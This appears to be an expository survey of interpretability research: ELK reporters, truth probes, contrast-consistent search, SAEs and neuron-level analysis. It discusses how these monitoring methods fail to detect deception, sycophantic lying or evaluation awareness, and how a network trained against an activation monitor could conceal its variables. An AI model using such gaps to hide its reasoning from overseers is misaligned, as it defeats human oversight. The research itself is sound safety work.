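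Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the predictor and the human each use a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human's has a single variable for where the diamond is. They compare two reporters. The direct translator finds the diamond among the predictor's variables and converts its position into the human's terms. The human simulator uses only the footage and the plan to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

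| What happens | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes a photo over the lens, badly | Obvious photo | No | No |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first three cases correctly. The two reporters give the same answers on these cases, so they have the same training loss. They differ only in the last case, the one the reporter was meant to handle. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

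The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* shows that a reporter can still simulate a human when it is rewarded for answers that vary with the predictor's internal state or are hard to predict. Suppose a person watching the footage would be 70% sure that the diamond is there. The reporter can use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers and answer "yes" 70% of the time. Its answers then vary with the state without translating anything in it. If simulating the human is simpler than direct translation, this strategy may be too.

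These arguments concern the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, and they do not claim to know which reporter training would produce. They thought it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly. Whether this happens in real networks is partly an empirical question, and probes for truth come closest to testing it.

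### How far truth probes transfer

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes on a language model's activations for statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." They used the activation at the full stop of each statement. They call a probe's weights, w, the truth direction.

Each activation in their main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has 4,096 numbers, and their set of simple city statements has 1,594 examples, including those held back for testing. At least 2,502 independent directions are therefore at right angles to every labelled activation. Adding any of these to w leaves the reading of every labelled statement unchanged, but can change other readings by any amount. The labels alone do not determine the probe, and the fitting procedure selects one by penalising large weights.

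Early tests of whether truth probes transfer to new datasets were encouraging. *How well do truth probes generalise?* trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, using eight fitting methods and 18 datasets. In the middle and later layers, 36% of the probes kept more than 80% of the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the new dataset. The best probe, trained on questions about the topic of a text, kept 92.8%. But this measure is generous, because random guessing, at 50% accuracy, also keeps 80% when the directly trained probe is only 62.5% accurate.

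Poulis and colleagues measured transfer by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 0 means the probe always ranks the false statement higher. At layers 4 to 10, probes trained on plain city statements were nearly perfect on such statements but scored close to 0 on negated ones. By the middle layers, they did well on both. So some failures on negated sentences, like those Herrmann and Levinstein found, may come from probing too early a layer, where the direction that separates true from false still depends on whether the sentence contains "not".

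Difficulty caused failures that a later layer did not fix. A probe trained on single sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" separated true and false statements about cities almost perfectly, with an average AUROC of 0.96 at layer 25. But a probe trained on statements that count which of two cities are in a country scored only 0.57 when the list had five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the information was there in a form that a linear probe could read. (Longer lists also make longer sentences, and Poulis and colleagues could not rule out an effect of length.)

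Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, varied the kind of truth instead. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well among definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. To test sycophantic lying, the researchers asked the model a science question, asked it again after adding that an expert user favoured some answer, and counted a switch to that answer as a lie. For the other kind, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers labelled *true* statements as lies because they broke the user's expectation. The score of 0.55 fits neither a probe that reads literal truth, which should score close to 0 with those labels, nor a probe for this unusual sort of honesty, which should score close to 1.

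A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one, and Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists. But a sum of domain-specific directions could produce the same result. If one direction separates true from false in domain A and barely varies in domain B, and another does the reverse, their sum will work in both but may not work in domain C. Ying and colleagues suggest something similar to explain why steering a smaller model along the general direction slightly reduced its preference for correct answers, while steering along most domain-specific directions slightly increased it. They recommend training on the most diverse data possible and warn that coverage is never guaranteed.

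They also found that a weighted measure of the angle between two probes predicts how well one will transfer to the other's domain, with an R² of 0.98. But calculating the angle requires labels from the new domain to train the second probe.

Better labels can help a probe transfer without training on more domains. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) probed three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters to detect whether the models' own answers were correct. An ordinary probe might learn that wrong answers tend to be longer. To prevent this, they added "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was the right verdict. Each combination appeared equally often, so neither the answer nor the added word could predict the label by itself.

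The probes, trained on one set of trivia questions, had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on a second set and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third. Ordinary probes did better on the original questions for two of the three models, but worse in five of the six tests on new questions. This would fit with the ordinary probes having relied on shortcuts, but the two kinds of probe also read different tokens, which may also explain the difference. These scores are far too low for a reliable lie detector.

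Bhandari and colleagues also found that nonlinear probes beat linear ones, and inferred that a single direction misses some of the information about correctness. This inference is doubtful because their labels record whether the added word is the right verdict, which is an XOR-type combination of the word and the answer's correctness. A linear probe can fail on such labels even if the network stores correctness along a single direction.

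### Finding truth without labels

If labels are the obstacle, one could instead look for a property that behaves as truth should. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned each yes-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They subtracted the average activation of each group, so that a probe could not simply detect the last word. Then they searched for a linear probe that minimised

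L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over all pairs, where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's probabilities that the "yes" and "no" texts are true. The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second rules out the easy solution of making both 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25.

This method, contrast-consistent search, averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%. In one model, misleading examples in the prompt reduced the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy stayed above 82%. This was some of the first evidence that a readout could stay accurate while a model's answers got worse.

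Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss has little to do with truth. Take any yes-no property of the questions, such as whether a question contains the letter z. Let f be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and set

p⁺ = f and p⁻ = 1 − f

The first term is [f − (1 − (1 − f))]² = 0. The second is also 0, because either f or 1 − f is 0. So every such property has a loss of 0, and so does falsehood, which is truth with the two answers swapped. Burns and colleagues used labels to decide which side of their probe meant "yes", though they describe a way to do this that in principle needs no labels.

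The proof allows probes of any form, and a linear probe might not be able to express most of these properties. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what the search finds in practice. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts that asked whether film reviews were positive. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many runs of the search instead learned to distinguish "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies and gave her opinion of each review, and the search found her opinion.

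Two simpler methods that ignore consistency also found the added words and Alice's opinion. One of them, which takes the direction along which the paired activations differ most, had been about 97% as effective as contrast-consistent search on the original datasets. The early success of contrast-consistent search therefore seems to have come mostly from the paired texts, in which truth happened to be prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the same point about the averaging step, which removes the most prominent difference between the texts but doesn't ensure that the next most prominent one is knowledge.

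Adding more laws of logic would exclude "Banana" and "Shed" but might not exclude Alice, whose beliefs can obey every law of logic and still be wrong. The conclusions a human would draw from the vault's footage can also be consistent but wrong, so consistency cannot distinguish the direct translator from a simulator of a consistent human.

### Readings that change for irrelevant reasons

A probe can also rank every labelled case correctly while its score partly measures something else. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a simple example. Let T be 1 if the target property is present and 0 if it isn't, and let N do the same for a nuisance, an irrelevant property that may be correlated with the target. Compare the scores

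s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN

with α between 0 and 1. Both have an AUROC of 1, because every case with the target scores at least 1 and every case without it scores at most α. But if α is 0.6, a case that has only the nuisance scores 0.6. Anyone who set the threshold at 0.5 using cases without the nuisance would get it wrong.

Klein measured how much probes of two language models respond to a nuisance property by editing texts to change only that property. The probes read properties such as sentiment and occupation, and the target and nuisance matched in 90% of their training data. For telling surgeons from nurses, 65 probes of one model were statistically as good as the best, with an AUROC of about 0.998. Changing the subject's gender moved their scores by 9% to 42% of the gap between the two occupations. In restaurant reviews, changing the reviewer's opinion of the food moved the scores of equally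 accurate service probes by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service.

The probes came to depend on the words "I" and "my" mostly because of their training data. Reviewers use these words about equally often in good and bad reviews, but Klein selected training reviews in which they went with one sentiment. With balanced training data, the dependence mostly disappeared. Choosing probes by their accuracy on reviews where the words went with the opposite sentiment also reduced it, with little loss of overall accuracy.

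Both remedies require someone to name the nuisance variable and label cases where it differs from the target. In the vault example, the nuisance variable is whether a person would believe the diamond is there, and the target is whether it is there. The cases where the two differ include undetectable thefts, which nobody can label.

A prompt's wording can have a similar effect. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes for whether a model's activations distinguish tests from ordinary use. Researchers usually build such a probe by averaging activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and subtracting the average on prompts that don't. The method does not specify how to word the prompts. Noël wrote six versions of each kind around identical tasks, and pairing them gave 36 directions for each model.

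Directions from the same wording but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The average similarity between directions from different wordings was 0.37. Noël also asked whether larger models in the Qwen2.5 family separate tests from ordinary use more clearly. The correlation between size and probe score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15. Two published studies had disagreed about whether this correlation was positive or negative, and both their results fall within that range.

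Four models are very few for a correlation, and Noël acknowledges that chance would often produce both positive and negative correlations. But the trend for each wording was largely the same on separate halves of the test items, so it was not just noise from the choice of items. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores. Adding test items would barely improve the comparison, and Noël estimates that a defensible comparison needs at least nine wordings, even on generous assumptions.

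A classifier that only counted words could tell the evaluation prompts from real requests with an AUROC of 0.993, so a probe could score highly even if the model doesn't represent being tested.

Researchers often build truth probes in the same way, although Noël did not measure them. Poulis and colleagues found a comparable effect in truth probes. When they put "Is the following correct?" before simple statements about cities, the truth direction was almost at right angles to the one found without the question. Directions found with differently worded questions were much more alike. A rule for reading truth from any state would have to specify how to handle such changes, which a single direction fitted to one prompt doesn't do.

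### Radical interpretation and thought logging

A uniform procedure needs something other than labels to determine its readings. Philosophers have considered the same problem for people. In 1974 David Lewis asked how to work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means by his words, using only the complete facts about Karl as a physical system. Lewis called this task radical interpretation, a term Donald Davidson had introduced a year earlier. Davidson allowed the interpreter to use only behaviour.

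As Chalmers points out, Lewis's task was never practical for people, because nobody has full knowledge of a brain. Researchers do have nearly all the facts the task requires for a neural network. Chalmers proposes turning the task into an engineering project called thought logging. A thought logger would use the computational facts about a system and relevant facts about its surroundings to list the system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record a goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move wins, and then a goal of making that move.

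The log could not be complete, because a system that believes it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or Tuesday, and so on endlessly. Chalmers suggests recording only active attitudes, which would be found in a network's activations, and leaving out beliefs stored only in its weights. Another option is to record only the most important attitudes.

### Information and use

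To fill in the log, researchers need a theory of what makes a state represent one thing rather than another. Chalmers finds two principles in most such theories. According to the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, so neurons that fire when an edge is in view represent edges. According to the use principle, a state represents what it helps bring about in later processing and behaviour. If amplifying a pattern makes a system talk about cats or look for them, that is some evidence that the pattern represents cats.

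Probing looks for information in a network's internal states, and interventions test whether the network uses it. The Othello results are persuasive because they combine the two. Chalmers describes a method that relies almost entirely on testing use. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and its output for people who wanted to see the tower was then to fly to Rome. But the model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", as it should have if the edit had changed a general belief about where the tower is.

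Neither principle seems to be enough without the other. The information principle works well for perception, but it is hard to say what a state for *addition* or *democracy* should correlate with. The use principle often leaves several interpretations open. For example, one principle is that a system wants whatever its actions would bring about if its beliefs were true. If the vault's AI covers a camera, it might want to hide a theft and believe that covering the camera will do so, but the action fits equally well with wanting to protect the diamond and wrongly believing that thieves avoid covered cameras.

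The extrapolation problem also applies to the information principle, because someone has to choose the relevant conditions. Some theories use the conditions under which the system learned, and others use its current ones. If the diamond was present in training whenever it appeared to be, a state that correlated with its being present also correlated with its appearing to be present. Examining how the predictor uses the state could help without new labels. Researchers could change the state and see whether the predictor changes only what it expects the camera to show, or also what it expects a scale under the pedestal to read. They would still have to decide in advance which effects a belief about the diamond should have.

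### What probing leaves out

A thought logger built from ordinary probes would need a new probe and new labels for every proposition, and labels for goals would be hard to find. Chalmers adds that even for beliefs, ground truth is much harder to get in realistic settings than in board games.

Compositional probes reduce the number of probes and labels needed. In a 2024 method by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, which Chalmers describes, one probe finds names in the activations and another finds countries. A third finds which name goes with which country by checking which pairs share values in a particular subspace. For a text in which Greg lives in Italy, the combined output is LivesIn(Greg, Italy). With 100 names and 100 countries there are 10,000 such propositions, and separate probes would need labels for each. Compositional probes need to learn only the names, the countries and how the model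 pairs them. Researchers still have to choose the types of concept and the relation in advance, and Chalmers considers the method suggestive but far from open-ended.

For goals, one could try the approach that Burns and colleagues used for truth, and search for something that has the right structure. Hänni, writing for a team of alignment researchers, proposed this before anyone had run the experiments. Preferences that satisfy the standard axioms of decision theory can be represented by utilities, and the utility of a gamble is then the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

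U(A with probability p, otherwise B) = p·U(A) + (1 − p)·U(B)

Researchers could look for a feature whose values obey this equation when a model considers gambles, but Hänni points out that the expected value of *any* quantity obeys it. If outcome A brings 10 mm of rain and B brings none, an even gamble between them has an expected rainfall of 5 mm, as the equation requires. A model that forecasts rainfall would therefore pass the test whether or not it preferred rain. Hänni suggests using prompts or further training to make a model's preferences more prominent, but the experiments with Alice suggest that prominence is an unreliable guide.

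Studying how a system uses a state seems more promising for identifying goals, because a goal should affect which action the system chooses and a forecast alone should not. But researchers would need to know what the system predicts its actions will do before they could tell which goal explains a choice.

### When content depends on the environment

All these methods look for content inside the network. Many philosophers think that some of that content lies outside the network, a view called externalism. In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. A person on Earth and her double on the other planet could be in the same internal state, but her word "water" refers to H₂O and her double's refers to XYZ, so their beliefs differ too.

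If externalism is right, two copies of a network could have identical weights and activations but represent different things. One copy of the vault's predictor might be connected to cameras in Geneva and the other to cameras in Antwerp, so their beliefs would be about different diamonds. No rule that takes only the network's internal state as input could tell those beliefs apart.

Chalmers has three replies. A thought logger could also take facts about the environment as input, though it is not obvious how to specify these in advance, and some may be unknown. It could record only narrow content, the part of a belief's content that depends on internal states alone. Or it could use environmental facts where they are available and, elsewhere, descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water".

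The last option would be enough for most safety purposes. An entry such as "the diamond these cameras show is gone" would let an operator raise the alarm in either city. But if a network learned about the world only from text, or now receives its inputs from a simulation, it may be unclear what "these cameras" refers to. The log would then need to record how the network is connected to the world, as well as what happens inside it.

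## Decomposing activations without labels

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns a set of features from a large sample of activations, then applies the same rule to every activation the layer can produce, which makes it a natural candidate for a uniform procedure.

SAEs became popular because individual neurons looked hard to interpret. In one well-known image model, a neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) called neurons the most natural computational unit of a network, but not "a natural unit for human understanding". The leading explanation was superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. This works if only a few features are active at a time. An SAE is meant to recover these directions.

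### How an SAE works

An SAE has two parts, which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write as

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder converts the activation h into a code z, which has one entry per feature and usually far more entries than h. The step σ makes most of them zero. It may replace negative values with zero, or, in a TopK SAE, keep only the k largest values. The decoder then adds up the feature directions, which are the columns of W_dec, in the proportions given by z. Training minimises

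L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × penalty(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes codes with many active features and is often the sum of the entries of z. TopK SAEs can omit it because k already limits the number of active features.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers, but the network stores three features in it, along directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

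In this example, the encoder takes the dot product of h with each direction and replaces negative results with zero. For h = (2, 0), the products are 2, −1 and −1, so the code is (2, 0, 0) and the decoder returns 2d₁, which equals h. The code (3, 1, 1) would also decode to h, because d₂ and d₃ add up to −d₁, but its entries total 5 instead of 2, so it has a larger penalty.

If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, h is (0.5, 0.87). The code is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the decoder returns only half of h. This interference between features is why superposition depends on features rarely being active together.

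### Naming the features

An SAE produces a list of numbered features and their strengths. Researchers have to name the features before they can use them to interpret the network. They usually collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly and ask a language model what the passages have in common. To score the resulting description, they give it to a language model with a mixture of passages and ask which ones activate the feature. In a variant called fuzzing, they mark some tokens in each passage, and the model judges whether those are the ones that activate the feature.

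The descriptions rely on known structure because they use concepts that people and language models already have. A feature that tracks something regular but unfamiliar will therefore tend to score badly, while one that follows a familiar word will score well whether or not the network uses it. Like a probe's accuracy, the score measures agreement between activations and a property that someone can recognise from the text. The main difference is that here the property is chosen after training.

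### Different runs, different features

If SAEs uncovered a network's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find roughly the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights. Paulo and Belrose matched the features of two SAEs one to one, first by encoder weights and then by decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

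SAEs with about 32,000 features, trained on one MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Training nine SAEs on the Pythia layer still did not come close to producing a complete list of features, since about 35% of a typical SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features had convincing descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest available match in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words. Someone who trained only that other SAE would have had no sign that the country-name feature was missing.

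Agreement depends heavily on the type of SAE. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that over 90% of features were shared, but they used smaller SAEs with a penalty instead of TopK. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) varied k in SAEs trained on a billion tokens and found that about 64% of features were stable across seeds at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and almost none at k = 256. The network does not determine k, so a researcher's choice of k can decide whether there seems to be a stable list of features at all.

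Gerasimov and colleagues report more favourable results. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and looked for each feature of one SAE in the other 95, comparing only their decoder directions. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them, but most features reappeared either almost every time or almost never. The unstable features were active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones), and 39% of their descriptions mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable features. Removing a set of stable features also harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

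They also found that the unstable features of different SAEs span similar subspaces, though their individual directions differ. Each SAE seems to use different axes for the same subspace, much as a rotated layer holds the same information in different coordinates. If so, the disagreement reflects a failure to identify individual features rather than plain noise. But the subspace's effective dimension is around 60% of the layer's, so a good deal of overlap would be expected anyway.

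Instability in rare and weak features may not matter much for a rough picture of a layer, but it matters more when someone wants to rule out a particular feature, such as one active only when a model is deceiving its user. Such a feature might well be rare, so its absence from one SAE would be poor evidence that the network lacks it.

### SAEs on networks with random weights

Stable features could still reflect the text rather than anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE, had a 70-billion-parameter language model describe them, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

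The random networks scored somewhat worse than the trained ones in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. In the largest model, the score curves for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers fed the trained model a fresh random vector at every token, so that even repeated words got unrelated vectors, and scores were close to chance.

The descriptions can make features sound more sophisticated than they are. In an untrained copy of the largest model, one feature's description began with nouns for people who train others, but the feature's strongest examples were all of the word "trainers", including one in a passage about Asics running shoes. Another feature, in a copy with random layers but trained embeddings, was described as representing adjectives of size, but it responded to "small" in every example shown.

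One explanation is that text is already a sparse mixture of features before the network touches it. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z contains a few active features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The features in z are as sparse as before, but their directions are now those in WD. An SAE can therefore recover them from an untrained layer. Heap and colleagues used small simulations to show that this is plausible, and that random nonlinear layers may also make their inputs look sparser. They did not determine which effect explains the results for language models.

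Another measure did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract things. In the random networks, features at every depth mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs can find learned features in trained networks, but their result shows that a good average description score is not evidence that an SAE has done so. They recommend random-network baselines, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does for probes.

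### Features of the activations

In 2025, critics of SAEs argued more generally that methods that decompose one layer in isolation are likely to find features of the activations, which describe how the layer's numbers vary. Researchers want features of the model, which its later computations depend on. The critics' argument has four parts, each describing a way the two kinds of features can differ.

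A layer's activations can contain structure that the network does not use. Suppose every input (x, y) lies on a complicated curve, but the network processes x and y separately, without using the relation between them. The curve will still appear in the activations, and a good sparse autoencoder (SAE) will describe it. Real text contains many relationships that no network has the capacity to use.

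Even when the network uses a structure, an SAE may divide it differently than the network does. It might cover a curve with 500 features, each for a short segment, while the network uses 100 directions, spaced widely along most of the curve and closely where precision matters. The activations alone do not show which segments matter to later layers.

The sparsity penalty can also favour combinations over their parts. Suppose a layer represents red, blue, square and circle with one number each, so that a red square is (1, 0, 1, 0), and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE could describe this activation with two features, "red" and "square", each with strength 1, or with a single "red square" feature with strength √2 ≈ 1.41. The single feature reduces the number of active features from two to one and the total strength from 2 to 1.41. An SAE with four features will therefore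 learn the four combinations, even though the network doesn't use them as units.

Finally, computing something can leave by-products. A small network can compute |x| from two neurons:

h = (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)), output = h₁ + h₂

The input 3 gives h = (3, 0), and −3 gives (0, 3). An SAE with two features can reconstruct every such activation perfectly with only one feature active at a time, and the features are easy to name "positive" and "negative". But the network uses only the sum of the two values, so later layers receive the same value for 3 and −3. In the critics' example, ten neurons together approximate x², and one direction matters to the output while nine others are by-products. In a large layer, tens of thousands of such calculations could overlap, and each would contribute by-products that look like features.

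*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* rejects a related assumption, that the features a model computes with must form a basis or dictionary for its activations. For example, the |x| network's one useful feature, the sum, is not enough to reconstruct the layer's activations, so an SAE that found only that feature would have a large reconstruction error.

### Replies to the argument

Some researchers replied that interventions can later distinguish the model's features from the rest. Interventions can reveal that a feature has no effect, but in the |x| network, increasing either "positive" or "negative" raises the output, so both would pass a simple steering test. Only comparing their effects would show that the network treats them alike. The critics added that a direction close to a true feature would also pass, and that researchers seldom know exactly what the right effect would be.

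Others questioned whether the network's own breakdown matters. If red squares and red circles are the only red things, those two features together have the effect of "red". Knowing which human concepts a model represents would be valuable even if the model divided them up differently. The critics answered that this defence works equally well for the raw list of neurons, which represents the activations with no error. If someone has to study later layers to assemble the right features, the SAE has not served its purpose.

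An SAE with a small dictionary may learn individual colours and shapes rather than their combinations, because 100 colours and 100 shapes need only 200 features separately but 10,000 in combination. The critics accepted that SAEs sometimes find the separate parts. They seem right, though, that whether the network uses the parts or the combinations cannot be determined from one layer's activations.

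The obvious remedy is to include information about later computation. In the |x| network, the gradient of the output with respect to the two neurons is (1, 1) for every input, which is the direction corresponding to their sum. A more practical attempt is the transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it has to imitate the computation. But if an MLP only rotates a plane in which the data lie on a curve, a transcoder may still divide the curve into segments and learn to rotate each one.

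Decomposing the weights directly would avoid some of these problems, since the weights contain the whole computation. But we can learn little from the weights alone about what the parts of that computation represent. Someone who understood exactly how a classifier separates A from B still couldn't tell whether it was safe without knowing what A and B were.

### Simple features that dominate a layer

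An SAE's reconstruction error also gives more weight to features that account for more variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which variance is a misleading guide to importance. A small network learned to report two yes-or-no properties of its input, one linear and easy to compute and the other highly nonlinear. It reported both perfectly on new inputs, and its last step was the same kind of linear classification for each. But the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output, and the hard one only about 5%.

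The bias extended to individual neurons. More neurons carried information about the easy property than about the hard one, and those that carried information about the hard property usually responded more strongly to the easy one. Comparing whole networks was also misleading, because a network trained on both properties looked very similar to one trained only on the easy property and very different from one trained only on the hard property.

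Part of the gap arises because networks tend to learn simple properties first. It narrowed when the researchers trained networks on the hard property first. The rest seems to arise because there are many ways to compute a nonlinear property. XOR, for instance, can be computed from several sets of intermediate boundaries, and no single linear map converts one set into another. A network that mixes several of these solutions spreads the property thinly over many dimensions.

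Lampinen and colleagues did not test SAEs, but an SAE that dropped the hard property entirely would lose only about 5% of the variance, so it could look excellent while missing half of what the network does. A method that ignored variance and treated every dimension equally would mostly describe noise, because this network has two outputs and all but two dimensions of the layer must therefore be irrelevant to its behaviour.

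Interventions can confirm that a feature matters, but researchers usually intervene on features that another method has already picked out. If that method is biased towards simple features, the list of confirmed features will be too. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from behaviour instead. In their network, removing the easy property would leave half the task unaffected, so researchers would know to keep looking. But nobody has a complete list of a language model's behaviours to check against.

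### Computing on encrypted data

In the extreme case, the form of a representation could reveal nothing at all about the computation. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A toy version for addition encrypts a digit by adding a secret random digit and keeping only the last digit of the result:

3 with key 8 becomes 1

4 with key 9 becomes 3

Adding the encrypted digits gives 1 + 3 = 4. Decrypting this means subtracting both keys, which total 17. The result, −13, wraps around to 7, the sum of the original digits 3 and 4. If the keys are fresh each time, every encrypted digit is equally likely whatever the original, so a probe given only the encrypted digits could not recover the originals better than chance. Fully homomorphic encryption also supports multiplication, so it can perform any calculation built from additions and multiplications.

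A system built this way could run an orderly algorithm on encrypted numbers that look like noise. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on those numbers would find no structure, but anyone with the key could still recover the variables. So an unreadable layer does not prove that a network lacks orderly internal variables.

Lampinen and colleagues point out that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that similar constraints may push brains and trained networks towards simpler formats. That seems a good reason not to expect full encryption in an ordinary network, since its capacity is limited and hiding its variables has no benefit. A network that has to produce readable text must also decrypt its results before it outputs them. This argument does not exclude ways to obscure a property that take less computation, and it is weaker if someone trains a network against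 a monitor that reads its activations, because concealment then has a benefit.

### The case for reading neurons

In 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as SAE features do. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders and found that many of the active features in late layers duplicated individual neurons, with matching input and output weights. The other features varied more between training runs and had changed less from their random starting values. They also did not match how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input. On this evidence, the features that a transcoder finds most reliably are often the MLP's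 own neurons.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) makes the broadest claim. It estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

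The models, tools and standards all changed in between, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Cammarata says the 90% comes from preliminary audits and depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job. Some jobs that seemed unrelated turned out to be related on a closer look. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also became active in other places where the next word was "boat". A tool that used only earlier words had missed this.

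Cammarata also reinterprets the evidence for superposition. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a car feature in an image model that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and they thought this was how the network stored the feature. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination, which would make the original example a feature of the activations rather than of the model.

### How researchers tested the neurons

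In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. For each token, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the circuits involved, meaning what drove the neuron and what later components did with its output. Most neurons had one group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons and tested them in three ways:

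- A judge model used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be repaired.
- Text written from the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

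The 95% figure comes from the least demanding of these tests. If a neuron responds to Colorado, a judge who thinks it responds to American geography will rarely go wrong on random text. Passages about Wyoming would be more likely to expose the mistake. The simulation result is stronger because it connects the description to the neuron's effect on the model.

A description that works for a neuron might also work for any direction in the layer. Researchers can check this by describing random directions with the same procedure and comparing the scores. If the random directions score as well, the success comes from the text or the describing method and gives no reason to prefer neurons. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of neurons' circuits. The 95% accuracy doesn't show whether the neuron is a special direction, because random text only tests whether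 a description picks out the right passages.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons contribute as well as what makes them fire. A neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so its output can be much simpler than the range of inputs that activate it. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both a password-cracking tool and an author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An automated description based on when the neuron fires did not mention John.

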